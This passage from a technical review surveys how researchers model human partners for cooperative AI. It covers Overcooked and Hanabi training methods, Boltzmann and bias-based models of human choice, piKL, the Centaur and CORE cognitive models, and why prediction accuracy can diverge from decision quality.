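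In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more soups when paired with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population training or with a model cloned from human play (p < .001 for each comparison). They also preferred it as a partner. One participant wrote that some agents "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

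The agent needed to train with unskilled partners. When the researchers trained it only with fully trained partners, the average number of deliveries it and its partner made per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a proxy human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. People in the study spent much of their time standing still, which beginners and clones of people often do but skilled self-play agents rarely do.

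However, the comparison put human data at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of them to train the cloned partner, whereas Carroll and colleagues had used about eight games. The newer clones did better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two. The study therefore shows that training with 96 artificial partners can work better than training with a single clone based on two or three games.

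### Partners who want something else

Every partner in such a crowd is trained to maximise the game's official score, though some are only partly trained. But people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, so every trained partner cooks onion soup. The final agent therefore never trains with a partner who uses tomatoes. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent adds an onion and ruins the order.

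Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a private reward:

```
R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w₁ · φ₁(s, a₁, a₂) + w₂ · φ₂(s, a₁, a₂) + ...
```

Each φ records whether a particular event has happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will cook tomato soup even when onions would earn more. Each partner learns to maximise its private reward alongside an agent that maximises the official one. The researchers then discard partners that behave too much alike, add others that maximise the official reward, and train the final agent with this pool.

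Yu and colleagues prove that for any human policy that does not adapt to its partner, there is a private reward under which that policy is a best response. This guarantee is weak because a private reward that is always zero trivially makes every policy a best response. In practice, the method's success depends on whether random weights on a hand-picked list of events produce partners who resemble people.

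The new method seems to help in the tomato kitchen. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent's team scored 278, while teams with agents from three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. The researchers also tested the agents with 60 volunteers divided among five kitchens. The new agent did about as well as the others in two simple kitchens and better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with many different orders, it scored 383, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever added tomatoes to a person's half-finished tomato soup, but it had no advantage when people cooked onion soup.

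None of the agents in this study had trained on human data, so the results do not show whether random preferences can replace it. The method still relies on human knowledge, because a designer had to decide which events people might care about.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to a language model. The model describes different styles of play in words and then writes a program for each, and the agent trains with these programs. *PopGen* then tests the agent with scripted partners that the language model had not seen. In *Overcooked*, the agent scored 31 on average with its least compatible partner, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. Its score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 45. Language models learn from human writing, so this method, too, draws on information about people.

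### Generating new partners from recordings

Liang and colleagues questioned whether any list of individual partners could cover how people play. Their method, GAMMA, learns a model that generates new partners. An encoder network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarise how a player behaved, and a decoder network predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, often one whose behaviour falls between that of recorded players. The recorded players can be people or artificial partners.

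The two sources can also be combined. The researchers trained the model on a large artificial population, then ran a small set of human games through its encoder, averaged the results and generated training partners around that average. Most of these partners resembled human players, but the model had still learned from far more play than the human recordings contained.

The study tested nine agents with 80 people, in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with two ingredients. The table gives average scores for seven of the agents. The maximum-entropy population is a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards partners for acting differently from one another.

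| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Two-ingredient kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from Fictitious Co-Play population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Generated from maximum-entropy population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from maximum-entropy population, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

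This time the agent trained with a cloned human beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Liang and colleagues used 24 artificial partners instead of 96, and for Counter Circuit they had the larger set of human recordings from 2019. But in Counter Circuit, the agent trained with the maximum-entropy population did much better than the one trained with a cloned human. Whether human data beats artificial partners therefore depends on the kitchen and on how researchers build the population.

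The combined method had the highest average in both kitchens. Its lead over the agent trained with a plain clone was large in Counter Circuit but not statistically significant in the two-ingredient kitchen (p = .43).

Generating partners could not make up for missing variety in the source data. One artificial population had never learned to cook with tomatoes, so the partners generated from it did not use them either. The resulting agent scored only 34.7 in the two-ingredient kitchen.

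### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues ran the kind of test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, the agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in constantly changing kitchens. A generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts.

A self-play agent trained in a single kitchen can memorise a routine, such as going to the third square from the left and picking something up. That routine fails when the objects move. Training in many kitchens is meant to teach the agent habits that work more widely, such as keeping out of its partner's way. These habits might also help it work with unfamiliar partners.

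Eighty people played with the agents, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, while its main competitors had trained in the one where they were tested. It still scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), but it scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do.

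People nevertheless rated the new agent above E3T. They found it more adaptive and less frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes lost points by giving way or by going along with a person's inefficient plan. Scores alone can therefore be misleading, especially because people can raise a poor partner's score by doing most of the work themselves.

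Training an agent in varied environments does not remove every arbitrary convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple game in which two agents earn a reward only if they meet at one of two goals. An agent trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation coped well when the goals moved but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. With both changes at once, it scored about half as much as the researchers' own agent.

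Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play, varies both partners and kitchens. They trained several agents separately in self-play, each across many kitchens, and used six of them, saved at early, middle and late stages, as partners for the final agent. That agent also trained in many kitchens and had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Jha and colleagues had earlier combined varied partners and kitchens without good results. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent, too, did clearly worse when paired with other AI agents if they removed the prediction task.

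They also tested the agents with 73 people, each of whom played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Their agent had not trained in either kitchen, yet it scored higher than all five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy population and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating. As it plays, it roughly estimates its partner's skill.

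The study did not include E3T or any agent trained on human data. The 2025 study by Jha and colleagues also had no agent trained on human data. Both studies show that agents can learn to work with people without recordings of them, but not whether recordings would have helped further.

### A card game with a hundred thousand human games

The *Overcooked* studies had at most a few dozen human games per kitchen. Researchers could compare methods using far more human games in the card game Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to work out what to play from a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Self-play programs average up to 24.6 with copies of themselves, but often by giving hints meanings that only the copies share.

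Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website where people play Hanabi. They used these games to build proxy humans. Cloning alone was not enough, because the clones went badly wrong in unfamiliar positions. In three-player games, teams of clones scored 0 about 71% of the time. The researchers therefore improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play:

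```
quantity to minimise = (1 − λ) × self-play loss
                     + λ × difference from the cloned human's action probabilities
```

The weight λ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to human behavior. The resulting proxies almost never scored 0 and still predicted human moves nearly as well as the clones did. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a similar result in driving, where Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky found in 2024 that this kind of penalty made driving agents trained by self-play more compatible with people.

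Researchers who enter the challenge may train on only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The table shows average scores with the proxy humans.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Small set | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
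| Self-play with penalty | Small set | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone alone | Small set | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Proxy humans themselves | Full set | 22.8 | 20.9 |

The best two-player method under the challenge's rules, off-belief learning, used no human data. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had come from a fixed, simple policy. The agents then take a hint as literal information about the cards and cannot give it a private meaning. Other-play also tries to prevent private codes by stopping agents from relying on arbitrary labels, such as which colour is called red, but it did much worse.

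Fictitious Co-Play did poorly in Hanabi, even with 144 training partners. Hanabi allows so many conventions that a person's way of playing may not resemble that of any of those partners.

The amount of human data made a large difference. An agent trained as a best response to a clone scored 19.4 in two-player games with the small set and 22.6 with the full set. The higher score was close to the proxies' own and above that of off-belief learning. But the proxies were built from the same full set, so the agent's training partner was similar to the players it was tested with. Real people might differ more from that partner. As of the 2025 paper, the proxies had not played with people, and they matched the exact human move only about 63% of the time in two-player games and 43% to 44% in three-player games.

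Dizdarević and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek-R1. When they explained the human players' conventions to it, it scored 14.6 with three players, the highest score under the challenge's limits. With two players it scored only 9.9. The model dates from early 2025 and played 100 games in each setting, so these scores are weak evidence about current language models.

### Does human data only add variety?

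Since 2019, evidence has grown for the rival explanation, that much of the weakness of the early self-play agents came from narrow training. Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent trained with a clone of human play, and much of its success came from training with clumsy partners. Self-play across many kitchen layouts later worked better with people than Fictitious Co-Play did. E3T did well by adding random actions to its training partner's behaviour, although it also learned to predict its partner. An agent can learn to wait, step aside or use the other pot without seeing how people play.

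But the kind of variety matters too. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differed in the actions they chose. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, their own population was the least varied of the four, yet it produced the best agent. It had trained in many kitchens, which this measure does not capture. The tomato kitchen shows this more clearly, since partners can differ in skill, route and timing and still all cook onions.

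Liang and colleagues came closest to testing what human data adds once training is varied. Their agents learned from partners generated from the same artificial population, with or without the adjustment for human play. When the agents played with people, the adjustment raised the average score from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit and from 88.3 to 93.1 in the two-ingredient kitchen. Judging by the reported standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is probably real, but the gain in the two-ingredient kitchen could easily be chance. Human data therefore seems to add something, but less than the early comparison with plain self-play suggested. The adjustment might also have helped partly by improving the generated partners in general.

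To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one agent with a model cloned from human behavior and another with an artificial partner that is equally skilled and equally erratic but has no human habits, then test both agents with people. None of these studies made that comparison.

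## What makes a human model simple or complex?

The human models described so far are simple in some respects and complex in others, so they don't fit on a single scale. The theory-of-mind driver in the merge study planned five steps ahead and responded to the robot's plan, but drivers differed from one another only in a few weights. The clones of *Overcooked* players could learn much subtler habits, but they did not plan. Designers make several separate choices about complexity, and each affects how much data or computation the model needs.

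### Seven settings

| Setting | Simple choice | Rich choice | Main cost of the rich choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | One known goal | A vast range of unknown goals | A realistic sample of goals, and a way to infer them |
| Success in pursuing goals | Always picks the best option | Errors that depend on the situation | Recordings from many situations |
| Planning depth | Next step only | Many steps ahead | Computation |
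| What the person notices | Everything relevant | A partial view and false beliefs | Tracking beliefs as well as the world |
| Use of history | Current situation only | Everything that has happened so far | Longer recordings and larger models |
| Differences between people | One average person | A model for each person or group | Data on each person or group |
| Reasoning about the agent | None | Predicts the agent and responds | Working out both sides' plans together |

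Studies differ greatly in how many goals the person might have. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a Minecraft task in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A program can check 20 goals one by one against what the person has done so far, but 10⁴⁰⁰ are too many to list, so *AssistanceZero* uses a neural network trained to estimate which block the person wants in each position.

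Increasing a human model's planning depth mainly increases the computation it needs. An *Overcooked* player has six possible actions, which gives 7,776 sequences of five actions and about 60 million sequences of ten. Planning programs avoid checking every sequence, but they still need more computation to look further ahead.

Simple models also assume that people know what others will do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead models each person as having their own, possibly wrong, beliefs about how others behave. Designers then have to specify these beliefs, which the paper proposes basing partly on social norms.

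Modeling differences between people takes more data. Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, has a separately trained model for each band of skill ratings. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) puts the training data at roughly 10 million online games per model. Each model still represents a group of players rather than an individual.

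### Perfect and noisy rationality

The simplest goal-based model is a perfectly rational person. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the person takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

```
Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]
          (sum over all next states s′)

V(s)    = the highest Q(s, a) over all actions a
```

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest Q. A designer who knows the reward can use this model without recordings of people. But the model gives every mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake contradicts it.

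A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but not always:

```
P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))
           (sum over all actions b)
```

Researchers often shorten this to P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a)), where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a commuter has two routes, worth 3 and 2 points. At β = 0, the two routes are equally likely. At β = 1, the model predicts the better route 73% of the time, because e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73. At β = 5, this rises to 99%. β therefore controls how strongly a difference in value affects the predicted choice.

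*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews some theoretical support for the formula. Of all the predictions that match certain features of observed behaviour, it assumes the least about everything else. It also describes a person who has to spend energy finding out which option is best. But the paper argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models.

One problem is that the prediction depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the 2-point route has a near-copy that uses the next street over. With β = 1, adding it lowers the predicted share of the 3-point route from 73% to 58%, although the commuter's choice has barely changed. With ten versions of the worse route, the share falls to 21%. *LESS is More* (2020) raises this objection and proposes a model that also accounts for how similar each option is to the others. To use it, designers have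 to decide which features make two options similar.

Boltzmann rationality also handles consistent mistakes badly. If commuters take the better route only 20% of the time, no positive β fits, because the model always gives the better of two options more than half the probability. The closest fit is β = 0, which predicts an even split. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that in some environments, Boltzmann rationality predicts people no better than a random baseline. It proposes a probability distribution over whole policies, so that a simulated person can make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a smaller change and lets β vary with the state. The model can then describe a driver who is nearly perfect on an empty road and erratic at a busy junction, but the designer has to estimate a function instead of one number.

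### Biases with a definite form

Designers can also model a particular kind of mistake. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) does this by changing one part of the equation for a rational person at a time.

| Bias | Change to the rational model |
|---|---|
| Short planning | Count rewards for only h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + γV with (r + V) / (1 + kV) |
| Optimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescale |
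| Illusion of control | Raise each outcome's probability to the power n, then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Treat a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c · log(1 + r) |

Planning only a short way ahead can explain why some commuters avoid the better route. Suppose the 3-point route starts with a traffic jam that loses 1 point and then gains 4, while the other route gains its 2 points straight away. A commuter who considers only the first half of the trip compares −1 with 2 and takes the worse route every time.

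The logarithm in the last row also produces risk aversion. Offered either a certain 2 points or a coin toss for 5 points or nothing, a rational person takes the coin toss, which is worth 2.5 points on average. With the logarithm, the certain gain is worth log 3 ≈ 1.10 and the coin toss is worth (log 6)/2 ≈ 0.90, so the person takes the certain gain.

Each bias adds one number to estimate, but people may have several biases at once. Trying ten values for each of the five biases gives 100,000 combinations, and the program has to solve the planning problem again for each one.

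### Imitation, with and without planning

Behavioural cloning imitates recordings of people and needs no theory of their goals or mistakes. A memoryless clone chooses actions using only the current situation, with a policy π(a | s), while a clone with memory also uses earlier situations and actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 Minecraft building sessions by five people. A clone with memory predicted their actions better than one without. Memory may also let a single clone imitate both novices and experts, because a player's early moves reveal something about their skill.

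Clones often perform worse than the people they imitate, partly because small errors accumulate. A method called piKL addresses this by combining imitation with planning. Jacob and colleagues developed it for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances in which everyone moves at once. The method starts from an imitation policy τ and looks for the policy π that maximises

```
Σ π(a) Q(a)  −  λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )
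```

The first sum is the expected value of the person's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, log π(a) equals log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action, which gives

```
P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)
```

In the route example, suppose a clone trained on recordings predicts the better route 20% of the time. With λ = 1, piKL multiplies 0.2 by e³ and 0.8 by e², then rescales the results to add up to 1. It predicts the better route about 40% of the time.

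| λ | Predicted share of the better route |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

The model mostly imitates the recordings when λ is large and mostly plans when λ is small. If the clone assigns the routes equal probability, piKL gives the same prediction as a Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, raising λ moves the piKL prediction towards recorded human habits, whereas lowering β moves a Boltzmann prediction towards random choice.

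Whether 40% is a better prediction than 20% depends on the clone. If it learned from thousands of commuters at this junction, 20% is probably right and planning makes the prediction worse. Planning is more useful when recordings are scarce, or when people looked ahead in a way the clone failed to learn.

Jacob and colleagues combined the chess model Maia with a standard search method that solves nearly the same problem as piKL. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100. The researchers suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so a model of them gains more from planning.

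In Diplomacy, planning made the simulated players much stronger but did not clearly improve predictions. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. Search that was not tied to human play scored even higher but predicted human moves poorly.

The Minecraft models showed a similar pattern. Laidlaw and colleagues measured prediction by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the actions people took. The table shows results for people and models building alone.

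| Builder | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The reward-based model, which learned without human data to build as well as it could, built too fast and predicted human actions poorly. The clone predicted single actions best but built at about half the human speed. The piKL model predicted almost as well as the clone and built at nearly human speed.

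### Is noisy rationality too simple?

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that systems that learn from human feedback, such as ratings and demonstrations, should use human models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor might check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn and lose motivation during an interaction, while most models of them stay the same.

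People usually defend simple models by saying that they keep learning manageable. Lindner and El-Assady accept this and expect more realistic models to make reinforcement learning harder. Their paper sets out 18 research questions but does not test a richer model, so it doesn't show that the extra detail would be worth the added difficulty.

Rich models are also harder to identify, because different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Even β has this problem, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. If people take one route 73% of the time, β might be 1 and the difference 1 point, or β might be 5 and the difference 0.2 points.

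The more settings a model has, the more explanations there are to tell apart. A commuter who usually takes the 2-point route may not plan far enough ahead, may be following a habit, may not know about the other route or may simply like the view. Recording the same choice a thousand more times would not show which of these is true. But if the commuter switched to the better route after its traffic jam moved from the start to the end, not planning far enough ahead would become a more likely explanation.

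Methods for inferring people's goals are also hard to test on real people. To check whether a method infers someone's goals correctly, researchers have to know what the goals are. They can learn this only from what the person does or says, and the same biases may affect both. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people.

Models with strong assumptions need less data, but Yang and colleagues point out that these models take a lot of engineering and work well only if the assumptions are right. Lindner and El-Assady are surely right that people are not Boltzmann distributions, but designers can fix a model's errors one at a time. For example, making β depend on the state changes only one part of the Boltzmann model, and piKL adds a value estimate and one parameter to a behavioral clone.

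### Models trained on psychology experiments

Another way to build a rich human model is to train it on data from many psychology experiments. For *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and turned each session into text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

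Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. It assigned an average probability of about 64% to the options people chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These averages are geometric means calculated from the reported scores. Centaur also beat a specialised model when a task's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two.

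The comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately. In this comparison, the models had to predict people they had never been fitted to.

Some critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on four tasks with a false instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow the instruction and still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four. Given only the earlier choices, it remained better on two, though it predicted less well than with the full text.

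*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a broader test on 27 experiments, using smaller models trained on the same data. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. The models therefore use what happens in a task but make little use of the instructions. A designer who changes a task's rules only in the instructions can't count on such a model to change its behaviour.

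The objection by Namazova and colleagues is more serious for training a cooperative agent. Centaur's main tests measured how well it predicted a person's next choice from that person's real history. But a simulated partner has to continue from its own earlier choices, and a model that predicts well can still do this badly. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often, and the machines swap payout rates halfway through. A model that always predicts "same choice as last time" will be right on most trials, because people seldom switch, but it may never switch when it plays by itself.

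In this task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, not from people. In a second gambling task, which used human data, Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left, whereas people do. This result conflicts with an earlier report by Binz and colleagues of human-like exploration in the same task.

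Simulated choices can still be useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran experiments on 25 simulated participants at a time, with Centaur making the participants' choices. The researchers tested the resulting theories on ten human experiments and found that such theories can generalise to people.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers does not show that a system thinks as they do. These objections matter less to an engineer who only needs accurate predictions. But critics quoted in *Science* (2025) found that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. These are errors in predicting behaviour, and an assistant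 that trained with such a partner might expect too much of people's memory.

Centaur's size was largely unnecessary for the experiments it trained on. Oh and Gobet matched it on new participants with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Size mattered much more for new experiments, where their larger models were clearly better. Each doubling of the number of participants helped less than the one before, so Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would be more useful than adding participants to the same ones.

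*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters that uses a few established principles of memory. It stores what it failed to predict, forgets at a rate that depends on the context, and has several layers of memory. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although this may be partly because it was trained on sessions from all 62, while Centaur was trained on an older and smaller collection.

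Running by itself, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. With only one memory layer, it reproduced 22. It did worst on language and social judgment, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. It also did poorly on some planning tasks because it has no planning mechanism. A cooperative agent may need its human model to handle language and social judgment as well as planning.

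Researchers can also learn little about particular individuals from these models. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes giving a model like Centaur a person's age, nationality or questionnaire scores so that it can simulate that kind of participant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tried this with general language models on a dataset of 208,021 participants. The personal details made almost no difference to how well the models predicted each person's choices. As Oh and Gobet note, participants in these datasets can't be followed from one experiment to another, so researchers can't separate a person's lasting traits from their response to one task. Most of the sessions used to train CORE lasted less than an hour, too short to show how people change over weeks.

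## How detailed should a human model be?

Every extra detail in a human model requires more data, computation or engineering time. To decide whether a detail is worth adding, designers can measure how well the model predicts people's actions or how well an agent built on the model works with people, but the two measurements often lead to different conclusions.

### Prediction loss and decision loss

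Researchers usually measure prediction by cross-entropy. For each recorded action, they look up the probability p that the model assigned to it, then average the negative logarithms:

```
prediction loss = average of −log(p)
```

A perfect score is 0, which requires p = 1 for every action people took. The best clone of Minecraft players in the previous section scored 1.89, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% (e^−1.89 ≈ 0.15). AlphaZero's 6.85 corresponds to about 0.1%.

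Decision loss is the reward an agent gives up by relying on the model:

```
decision loss = J(π_best, π_H) − J(π_model, π_H)
```

J(π, π_H) is the expected total reward when the agent follows policy π and the person follows π_H. If π_best is the best response to the real person and π_model is the best response to the human model, the loss from using the model is J(π_best, π_H) − J(π_model, π_H). Designers can't calculate this loss directly because nobody knows the best response to a real person. But the first term is the same for every human model, so designers can rank models by having people work with the agents built on them and comparing the average rewards.

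In the doorway example, going is better than waiting if the person is more than 70% likely to give way. Suppose the true chance is 90% when the robot edges forward. Going is then worth 8 points, and waiting is worth 4.

| Predicted chance of giving way | Prediction loss | Robot's choice | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | Goes | 0 |
| 69% | 0.45 | Waits | 4 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | Goes | 0 |

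The second model predicts people better than the third but leads to a worse decision, because its estimate falls just below the 70% threshold. Raising the estimate to 71% would correct the decision, and any further accuracy would not change what the robot does. But the threshold depends on the penalty for a clash. If that penalty were 100 points instead of 10, the robot should go only if the chance exceeded about 95%, and the third model's overconfidence would cause a bad decision.

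*Who Needs to Know?* (2023) formally defines how much an agent has to know about its partner. The agent knows enough if the same response is best for all the partner policies that fit what it knows. Its knowledge contains nothing irrelevant if adding any other policy to these policies would make the best response unclear. At the doorway, "gives way more than 70% of the time" meets both conditions, so the robot doesn't need the exact figure or the person's reasons.

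*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the general problem. Engineers train a model to assign high probability to recorded data, then use it to pursue a reward that the training did not take into account. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of proposed remedies, reports that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

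### Why accurate predictors can lead to poor decisions

Cross-entropy gives every recorded moment the same weight. If a thousand moments of driving contain a single merge, a model can predict the merge wrongly and still score well, even though the car's safety may depend on that prediction.

Recordings also can't show how people would have reacted if the car had driven differently. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight traffic predictors with two planners in a simulator. A predictor's average error on recorded data had no significant correlation with how safely, quickly and smoothly the car drove, but its error during the simulated drives correlated strongly. Each predictor makes the car drive differently, so other road users react differently and the predictor faces situations that aren't in the recordings. The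 researchers estimated that this effect accounted for 77% of the mismatch between error on recorded data and driving performance with the simpler planner, and 70% with the more sophisticated one.

Detailed predictors also take longer to run. With the sophisticated planner running in real time, a predictor that assumed constant speed led to a driving score of 0.753, compared with 0.637 for LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the road map. When the simulator gave the planner 30 times as long, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.761 for the constant-speed predictor and 0.742 for LaneGCN. The best predictor in that test assumed constant acceleration and scored 0.779.

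Beyond some level of accuracy, further gains may not matter. In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the planner that kept contingency plans drove well as long as the average forecast error stayed below about 1.3 metres. The top 20 entries on one public prediction leaderboard differ by only 8 centimetres.

These predictors were all parts of a planner, but a human model can also serve as a training partner, and then its realism may be an even less reliable guide to its usefulness. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, compared rule-based and learned models of motorway drivers and of people handing over objects. They scored each model on how closely its movements matched those of real people and whether it covered the full range of human movement, then trained simulated robots with it. None of the scores consistently predicted which model would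 train the best robot, and the scores changed with how the researchers encoded the movements.

Even when Jiang and colleagues knew how the test humans would behave, training with different humans sometimes produced a better robot. No policy can outperform an exact best response to the test humans, but learning algorithms only approximate that response, and some partners may give better practice. For example, a car might learn to handle sudden cut-ins sooner if they happened more often in training than on the road. The test humans were also models, so the result still needs checking with people.

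A bigger human model is not necessarily a better training partner either. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that using a larger model to simulate the user produced better chat assistants if that model had learned from real users, but not if it was only role-playing. A later section covers simulated users.

### Put the detail where the interaction needs it

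Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that modellers should start from what makes an interaction succeed, judged by safety, performance and people's satisfaction. The more success depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately the model should capture that aspect.

In one experiment, for example, a robot and a person made tea together, and the work went smoothly if the person quickly understood what the robot was about to do. A model of how people interpret movement therefore helped, but a model of the person's arm would not have, because people could arrange their own movements as they liked. In another experiment, a robot unloaded dishes from a rack and handed them to a person, and a model of the person's arm movements was essential.

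How accurate a human model must be also depends on how much harm its errors can do. Markkula and Dogar distinguish what people prefer to do from what they are able to do. If a household robot misjudges how people pass each other in a hallway, someone may have to take a route they dislike. A self-driving car with a bad model may require someone to react faster than any human can.

The main examples come from driving. A simple model may be enough for a car that follows other cars in a lane, provided the simulated drivers keep their speed and braking within normal human ranges. A person surrounded by such cars might not notice anything odd, so exactly how the model estimates distance hardly matters. But real drivers sometimes react late or brake too hard. If the simulated drivers never do, a self-driving car that relies on them will not drive defensively enough. Including these rare extremes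 in the model might solve this without a detailed theory of attention.

Lane changes and merges require a more detailed human model. The simulated drivers need goals that stay consistent over time. They have to show what they intend, through their indicators or their position in the lane, and make room for others according to local norms. Markkula and Dogar suggest that this may take a theory of mind.

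One proposal for deciding what to include is to look at how people interact now and ask how far a modeller could simplify one aspect of the interaction before the outcome changed. The answer is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by removing that aspect from a model. This step is still necessary with machine learning, because engineers can't check whether a neural network has captured everything important about drivers until they know what is important.

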